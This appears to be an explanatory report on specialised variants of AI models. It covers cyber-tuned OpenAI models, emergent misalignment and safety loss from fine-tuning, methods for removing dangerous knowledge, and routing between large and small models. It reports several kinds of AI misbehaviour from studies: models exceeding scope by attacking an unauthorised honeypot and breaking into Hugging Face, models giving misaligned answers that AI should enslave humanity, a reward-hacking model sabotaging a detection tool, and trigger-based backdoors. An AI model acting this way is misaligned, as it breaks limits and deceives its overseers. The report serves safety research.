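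Sol's success on ExploitBench is also hard to reconcile with its 2.0% completion rate, unless its refusals depend heavily on how a request is framed. It evidently wrote many exploits in the test environment. If Sol refuses a task, a customer therefore can't infer that it lacks the skill, or even that it would refuse the same work in another setting.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. These results are useful in practice, but nobody reported giving Sol the same tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the further training contributed.

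### GPT-6 Cyber

The November model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI changed both the base model and the further training, so the gain reflects both changes.

The June and November ExploitGym scores come from different versions of the test, so comparing them can be misleading. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, and its successor scored 32.1% in November. OpenAI moved the test to a new internal implementation before the August comparison, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

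Comparisons with Astra are more informative about the specialised training. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that on a new test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber had a recall (the share of the flaws present that a model finds) of 40.3%, against 32% for Astra. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, so Astra's score of zero doesn't measure its skill. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, and if that accounts for the missing 5%, the test had about 20 tasks.

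OpenAI researchers also applied the model to real software, where it found 81 unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, it reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same testing system in July. The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA. Dividing that sum by the 948 exploits gives roughly $1,270 each. Again, the comparison is with a general model from the previous generation, and Astra might have closed much of the gap without any security training.

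OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, an aim that had been less prominent in the earlier models. The company measured this with a honeypot, a tempting service that the model could break into but had no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the honeypot alone in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the rate of violations fell from about one in 18 to one in 1,400. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 100% of tests.

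This is a large reduction in misaligned behaviour, and the model was also more skilled and refused few requests. However, its training included a simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to a CyberScoop report carried by The Vanguard USA. A honeypot that resembles the simulation would test behaviour the model had practised, so it would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it meets an unfamiliar way to exceed its limits.

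### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI changed its cyber models deliberately. Training a model further on one subject can also unintentionally change its answers about others, because the same weights produce all of its answers.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requests ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous acts, and others argued that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%,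 so the 20% figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see misaligned answers.

The broad misalignment depended more on the reason for the insecure code than on the code itself. It did not appear when the researchers trained a model on the same code but had the user request it for a computer security class. This is encouraging for cyber models, because their developers can train them on exploits that an authorised user has openly requested.

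The researchers also trained a model to accept harmful requests. It complied with them far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. A developer that checks only whether a variant still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment. The 95.0% completion rate of GPT-5.6-Cyber is likewise no evidence that the model has harmful aims of its own.

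In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found the same effect in other fields, training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but 99% of answers were coherent, so training had not simply broken the models. The effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. It also appeared with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible kind, so a developer can't assume that a small ΔW will have a small effect on behaviour.

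Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Training on bad advice strengthened this pattern, and when the researchers strengthened or weakened it directly, misaligned answers became more or less common. On this account, the easiest way for the model to fit thousands of bad answers is to act like the sort of character who would give them, and it then acts that way in other conversations too. Further training on only a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

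All of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, which a careful developer would try to remove. But a model could learn similar behaviour by accident through reward hacking. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats were possible. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also behaved badly in situations where cheating earned no reward. When the researchers had it work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

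The remedy was less complete than in the OpenAI experiments. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misalignment persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It kept cheating, but its other behaviour was affected much less. This fits the experiment with the security class, because the same action taught the model something different when it had permission.

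Cyber models face this risk more than most, because reinforcement learning rewards them for getting past barriers, and breaking into the scoring program can closely resemble breaking into the assigned target. OpenAI says it worked to reduce GPT-6 Cyber's tendency towards reward hacking. If Anthropic's findings carry over, this should have benefits beyond more accurate test scores.

### When harmless training weakens safety

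A developer can also weaken a model's refusals without training it on anything harmful. The best-known early evidence is in Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Their first result was that a customer could deliberately remove most of the safety behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples and less than $0.20 of training.

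The next experiment used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After training on it, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 16.1% of the harmful test requests, up from 0.3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from about 5% to over 30%. A customer who trained a model this way would have had no bad intentions and no reason to expect the change.

One explanation is forgetting. If the new examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training stops it from changing the weights that produced them. Refusals may be especially fragile because safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Whether a model starts with "I can't" or "Sure" usually determines whether it goes on to refuse or help. Training on thousands of helpful answers can therefore undo a refusal by changing only how answers begin.

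The loss of safety varies between fields. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) studied small specialised models for mathematics, programming and medicine. They found that specialisation had weakened safety in the mathematics and programming models, while the medical model, Google's MedGemma, remained well aligned. They also cite earlier reports of weakened safety in biomedicine, finance and law, so medical models can be affected too. Google's training method may have protected MedGemma, or the base model may have been more robust.

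Developers can preserve a model's refusals by including examples of them in the new training material. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, made a model substantially safer without noticeably reducing its ability. Adding too many made it refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In *MedSafetyBench* (2024), Han, Kumar and colleagues found that the medical models they tested fell short on medical safety. Training these models on examples of safe answers made them safer while preserving their medical performance.

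A customer who can't retrain a specialised model can try to correct it while it is running, for example by mixing in the token probabilities of a safer general model. Gan and colleagues found that this can sharply reduce the specialised model's accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the specialised model Mathstral got 79.0% right by itself and only 27.7% with guidance from Qwen3-8B. In most of the wrong answers, Mathstral had reached the correct result, but Qwen's influence kept it from stopping there and it went on to a different number. With guidance from Ministral-8B, a model from Mathstral's own family, accuracy fell only to 76.5%.

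Gan and colleagues propose adjusting the specialist's internal activations instead, in a direction they take from the safer model. They report that this beat earlier methods by up to 22.2% on safety benchmarks and preserved the specialist's skill. They tested models with 4 billion to 9 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the method works as well on a frontier model.

These remedies are harder to apply to cyber models because their developers want to remove some refusals. Safety examples have to teach such a model to write an exploit for an authorised test but refuse to write one for attacking a server without permission. The two requests may be worded almost identically, so the examples also have to teach the model where to look for evidence of permission.

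### What the base model's tests still establish

Tests of a base model are a good guide to the knowledge and skill its variants start with. If Sol can write an exploit, a developer should assume that GPT-5.6-Cyber can too unless tests show otherwise. This assumption can be wrong, as GPT-5.6-Cyber's poorer reports show, but when judging danger, it is safer to overestimate a variant's abilities than to underestimate them.

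The base model's failures are much weaker evidence about a further-trained variant than its successes are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. OpenAI then trained a version of Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, to be better at this kind of work. GPT-6 Cyber can very probably also find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but a new test is needed to establish whether it can attack fully hardened targets.

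The same asymmetry applies to capability thresholds. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, so a version with more security training was unlikely to receive a lower rating. But OpenAI could not infer GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating from Sol's "High" rating, because further training might have pushed the variant over the next threshold. OpenAI tested it again and concluded that it had improved on some specialised tasks but remained below "Critical", although it left the full system card for later.

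The original model's refusal results barely carry over to a variant when the developer has set out to change its refusals, and the experiments with Alpaca suggest that they are unreliable even when the developer has not. Developers also need to repeat tests for misaligned behaviour, preferably in the kind of work the variant will do. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to their open questions looked almost entirely normal until the phrase was added, and then the misalignment returned. A cyber model could likewise pass a general safety test and still behave badly once it has a target and a set of hacking tools.

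## Building a variant without a dangerous capability

GPT-5.6 Sol could write exploits but usually refused to, and OpenAI trained it further to make it comply. Anyone else with access to the weights could do the same. A variant that never had the ability resists this kind of retraining much better, because there is no existing ability for a short training run to uncover.

Building a variant without a dangerous capability matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can run such a model without its maker's classifiers, retrain it, and keep their copy if the maker later withdraws it. It also matters for a model on a company's own servers, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the weights don't contain.

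A developer can leave the dangerous text out of pretraining. It can also train the model on that text but confine the learning to parts of the model that the developer can later delete, or it can try to erase the knowledge from a finished model.

### Filtering the training text

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the biology most useful for weapons. Their safe stand-in for weapons knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as the genetic modification of viruses.

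The filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a simple program searched the whole training set for those terms. About 91.6% of documents contained fewer than two of them and needed no further checks. A small classifier then estimated the probability that each remaining document contained hazardous material, and rejected those above a threshold. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

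The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main phase of pretraining, it skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, 8.42% of the total. It used the classifier only in one version of the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They used WMDP-Bio to test what the models knew, but always picking the longest answer on that test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on tests of unrelated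 knowledge and reasoning did not measurably fall.

The models also resisted relearning the unwanted material when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text, and point out that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Finding such text would be easier for subjects where the useful papers are already public.

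Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of scoring documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate scorer on their artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. When they used a cheap classifier followed by Sonnet as a second check, the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of these weapons than one trained without a filter, and the cheap classifier worked better alone. The artificial documents had evidently been a poor guide to real ones.

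With that classifier, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Filtering the training data removed about a third of the model's margin over random guessing on questions that test dangerous knowledge, and even the unfiltered model had little of that knowledge. General knowledge, prose and programming did not suffer significantly at the chosen threshold. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, performance fell mainly in harmless chemistry and biology. They did not test whether further training could restore the dangerous capability.

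The two results probably differ largely because the teams were willing to discard different amounts of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Paying customers would not tolerate so many false alarms, but they are easier to accept in pretraining, because the developer can replace the lost documents and no user sees a blocked request.

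#### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. If a news report about a war contains two sentences on a disease, the filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show real weapons skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

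The classifier labels each token using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the training text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a blank marker.

With token filtering, the stricter version, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Models filtered either way scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology but did not affect knowledge of other subjects.

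Document filtering resisted retraining less well in this study than in *Deep Ignorance*. To catch up with the unfiltered model, a model with 1.8 billion weights and token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training, while a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. The two studies differ in subject, filter and measure of recovery, so document filtering may be very durable for a narrow topic such as weapons biology and less so for one as widespread as medicine.

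A model can still learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject after token filtering. Some researchers had worried that it would need to understand the subject to recognise those questions. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Refusals are useful even in a model with nothing dangerous to reveal, because it may otherwise invent an answer, as one of the filtered models did when it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

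Developers use filtering in products but publish little about it. OpenAI said in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

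Cost is the main obstacle to using filtering to make several variants, because each combination of permitted subjects needs its own pretraining run. A company that wanted one model with virology for vetted laboratories, another with cybersecurity for security teams, and a third with neither for the public would have to train three frontier models.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Gradient routing aims to get several variants from one run by controlling where a model stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight to improve the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this signal by a mask that depends on the example. The mask is usually 1 where the example may change the network and 0 where it may not. In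 its simplest form the update is

θ ← θ − η m(x) ⊙ g(x),

where θ is the weights, η the step size, g(x) the gradient from example x, m(x) its mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If every virology text has a mask of 0 outside one region, virology knowledge collects in that region, and the developer can delete it afterwards.

The original method blocked the gradient as it travelled back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. In selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues instead calculate the whole gradient first, then zero the entries for weights that should not be updated. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups.

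| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights the text may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle rule trains the model to work without the reserved part, so that deleting that part later, by setting its weights to zero, does little damage.

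Masking's main advantage over filtering is in how it handles the unlabelled group. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, the model uses it for similar text, so unlabelled examples mostly change that part too. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, compared with all of it under filtering. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

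In a more realistic test, researchers removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, masking made general learning 5% to 6% less efficient. When retrained, the masked and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps to regain their biology knowledge, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU.

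#### Several variants from one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. The output of a layer's main processing block is then

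h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the shared core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only a random selection of them, which was half in the main experiment. Freezing the core more often isolates virology better but makes the model worse at it. During general training, a random module is sometimes switched on as well, so that the core works with or without it.

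That experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Turning a module off left the model about as bad at that subject as one that had never trained on it, and with the module on it was about as good as a standard model. Producing the five variants the researchers compared took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. The modules also worked in combination, so four of them could produce 2⁴ = 16 variants.

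A developer could get much of this more simply by pretraining a base model without the restricted subjects and adding a LoRA adapter for each one. Roland and colleagues found that this matched GRAM as long as only one adapter was active. With all four active, performance fell in every subject, which would be a drawback for a customer permitted to use several. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. The team scored forgetting as the fraction of its training a standard model needed to become equally good at the subject, so a lower score means more was forgotten. With half of the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85.

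The team tested GRAM on models of up to 5 billion weights. Removal became more effective with size, but only relative to a standard model of the same size. Larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the work. This matters because the danger depends on what a person can do with the model, not on how it compares with a standard model. The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*.

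Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the research a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights. But it would have to keep them on its own servers for vetted customers, so a thief who copied the complete model would get the modules too.

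#### Other modular designs

Many large models consist partly of separable pieces. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a gate picks a few of them for each token. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model whose experts are trained separately, each on a different owner's private data. The developers then combine the experts without joint training, and can leave one out if its owner withdraws permission. The largest version has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active at a time, which makes it far larger than the GRAM models. The design was meant to respect data rights, though, and knowledge of a dangerous subject that also appears in public text would remain in the general expert, which every version includes.

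*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model already has into removable experts. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts, general text updates only the original ones, and both update the gate that selects experts. During training on general text, the method sets the removable experts' scores to −∞ so the gate can't select them. Because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous material, the hazardous knowledge they held is supposed to decay. A developer would not have to restart pretraining. However, the method freezes the attention layers and other shared parts, so any hazardous knowledge stored there might remain.

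Developers can also remove much smaller pieces of knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion weights, trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that its developer can remove any one of them. Each article uses 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, along with 500 that all articles share. Each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles on average, and only the combination is specific to one article. Deleting an article is meant to remove the facts found only there and keep those that related articles also contain. This is closer to honouring a deletion request than to removing a skill, which a model usually learns from thousands of sources.

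### Unlearning after training

Most developers who want a safer variant already have a finished model. Unlearning methods adjust its weights to suppress a subject, using a small set of examples to forget and another to retain. The most direct method minimises

L_retain − L_forget,

where each L is the model's average prediction error on one of the sets. The model therefore gets worse at the first subject while training holds the rest steady. Another method, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability when it meets the unwanted subject. RMU works on the activations inside the model and pushes them in a random direction.

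These methods take little compute and look successful until someone retrains the model. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran an experiment that helps explain why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. This is the best result that unlearning by outputs could achieve. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

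Its weights had evidently kept most of what it knew about Korean, and the copying had only stopped that knowledge from reaching the output. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only model, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three behaved alike before retraining, so testing their answers couldn't have distinguished them.

Retraining on harmless data can also bring knowledge back, much as the Alpaca training weakened refusals. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it quickly stopped working when the team trained the model on general Wikipedia text. The same training did not affect the filtered models.

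#### Distilling the unlearned model

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy. A developer can train one model, the teacher, to unlearn the subject, and then distil that model into a fresh one, the student. Where the training text touches on the subject, the student learns the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the actual next words. The student starts with no hidden knowledge of the subject and gets little chance to acquire any.

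Lee and colleagues found that distillation made all three of the unlearning methods they tried more durable, in some cases nearly as durable as perfect filtering. The result depends on the teacher, the model being distilled. In a test of removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, RMU left the teacher only 62% accurate on the skills it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for MaxEnt. Distillation worked less well with the damaged RMU teacher.

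Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α makes the removal more durable and the repair more costly. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining from scratch with a perfect filter, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

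Those figures come from models with about 100 million weights. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has around 2 billion, the method made unlearned biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to recover, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on. Developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

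### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra computation | Resistance to retraining | Harm to neighbouring knowledge | Largest model tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Under 1% for the filter, but a full training run for each variant | Held for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | No loss found in unrelated subjects | 6.9 billion weights | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Token filtering | A small fraction for the classifier, and a full run for each variant | 13 times as much text as RMU | Slight loss in biology after removing medicine | 1.8 billion | Rathi and Radford |
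| Selective gradient masking | 5% to 6% | 350 steps, against 50 for RMU | Less than strict filtering, more than weak filtering | 254 million | Shilov and colleagues |
| GRAM | About the same as one ordinary run, for all variants | Similar to filtering, in a small test | General performance close to a standard model | 5 billion | Roland and colleagues |
| Unlearning alone | Small | Low; knowledge returns quickly | Varies widely by method | About 2 billion | Lee and colleagues |
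| Unlearning, then distillation | 60% to 80% of a new training run at full strength | Close to filtering in small tests | MMLU down 4.88% on Gemma-2-2B | About 2 billion | Lee and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because each team chose its own subject, attack and measure of success. Filtering has the strongest evidence for a single open-weight model. GRAM looks better suited to producing a range of variants, but its retraining test was much weaker. All of these models are far from the frontier.

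### The limits of removal

All of these methods need someone to label the dangerous text. Absorption reduces the harm from missing labels, but Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half of their labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. If it never recognises hazardous chemistry written in trade jargon, for example, the chemistry module may never learn to absorb such text. Filters may also need to be more accurate for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted data in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for dangerous text, a filter for a larger training set would have to miss a smaller share of it.

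A model can also use knowledge from its prompt that isn't in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, which a model with web search might find itself. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

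The researchers reply that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for simple facts, but less so when a capable model could combine several papers and adapt their methods to a new problem. The filtered model's ability to use material it is given, a weakness here, could be useful on a company's own servers. A developer could train one filtered model and let only vetted customers connect it to a library of restricted material, which would create an access tier without a second set of weights.

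Filtering seems much less effective at changing how a model behaves than at removing what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text from pretraining data did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests can emerge from almost any text. If so, these methods are better suited to preventing misuse than misaligned behaviour. Chen and colleagues are more hopeful and propose filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or cheat in training, but they did not test the idea.

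Hacking is harder to remove than weapons biology because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. A model that can trace how a program handles memory can often find ways to make the program fail. Deleting every computer security text from the training data would leave that skill in place, and deleting the programming texts would ruin the model for most paying customers. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly.

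The successful cybersecurity experiments don't settle whether developers can build a variant that lacks dangerous cybersecurity skills. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted similar text. Lee and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. A model could do badly on both tests and still find a flaw in a web server by reading its code. It could also relearn cybersecurity skills through reinforcement learning, without any security texts.

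## Smaller models and automatic routing

A small model also lacks abilities that a larger one has, but nobody chose which ones. It may write a polite email as well as the larger model does, yet lose track of the argument in a long proof.

### How developers make a smaller model

The simplest way to make a small model is to pretrain it separately. The developer picks a design with fewer weights and trains it on the usual text. Each token takes less compute to process, so the developer can train the small model on far more text per weight.

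Distillation uses the large model as a teacher. Take a sentence that begins "The technician restarted the". Ordinary pretraining shows the small model one continuation, say "server", and treats every other word as wrong. The large model might give "server" a probability of 0.6, "router" 0.3 and "laptop" 0.05, so a single example teaches the small model that all three words fit, and roughly how well. Training lowers

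−Σᵥ p_L(v | x) log p_S(v | x),

where x is the text so far, v runs over every possible next token, and p_L and p_S are the probabilities from the large and small models. The small model rarely has room to match the large one everywhere. It can also pick up traits that the teacher's answers don't openly show.

A developer can instead compress a finished model. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, so a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantisation replaces each weight with s × q, where q is a whole number from −8 to 7 and s is a scale shared by a block of weights. If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.04, and similar small rounding errors occur across the model's billions of weights.

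OpenAI sells four size tiers. Whether it distilled the cheaper three from Astra is unconfirmed.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The first two prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and the others from its rate card. A more expensive model isn't always more capable. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost $15 per million output tokens in November 2026, while the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon cost $10 on an introductory offer, according to TecAdmin (2026).

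### How a router chooses

Customers can pick a model from a menu, or a router can pick for them. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, imagine an assistant that receives three requests: to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current returns policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account.

A router uses signals it can process quickly to estimate whether the small model will handle a request well enough. OpenAI's GPT-5 router used the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". A learned router is usually a small model itself, trained on several models' answers to past requests, as judged by people or automatic checks. If the estimate clears a threshold, the router sends the request to the small model. A request for help with a meeting note would clear almost any threshold. A question about a returns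 policy needs a search, since a model of any size may have learned an old version.

The account action shows why routers should not judge requests by difficulty alone. "Refund the last order" is easy to understand, but a mistake moves money. Abbas and colleagues want routers to weigh the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood. At current prices, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents from Astra and 1 cent from Sol. If Astra's error rate is one percentage point lower, the extra 3 cents is worth paying whenever an error would cost more than $3. For harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a severe clinical mistake, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability that must not be exceeded, regardless of the saving.

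After the router picks the small model, the system can check the answer and switch to the large model if the check fails. It can run the code the small model wrote, compare the answer with the retrieved document, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This only helps when the check detects the error, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass the agreement test.

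### What routing saves

If f is the share of work that goes to the large model, then

average price = f × large-model price + (1 − f) × small-model price.

With Astra at $40 per million output tokens, Sol at $10 and f = 0.2, the average price is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = $16, which is 60% less than using Astra for everything.

Here f is a share of tokens, which can differ a lot from the share of requests. Suppose a fifth of requests go to Astra, but its answers are five times as long because the questions are harder. Astra then produces 1.0 of every 1.8 tokens, so f is about 0.56 and the average price rises to $26.67.

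Escalation also raises the cost, because the customer pays for the failed attempt. If every request goes to Sol first and a fifth go on to Astra, the cost for answers of equal length is 10 + 0.2 × 40 = $18. Trying Sol first stops saving money once 75% of requests escalate.

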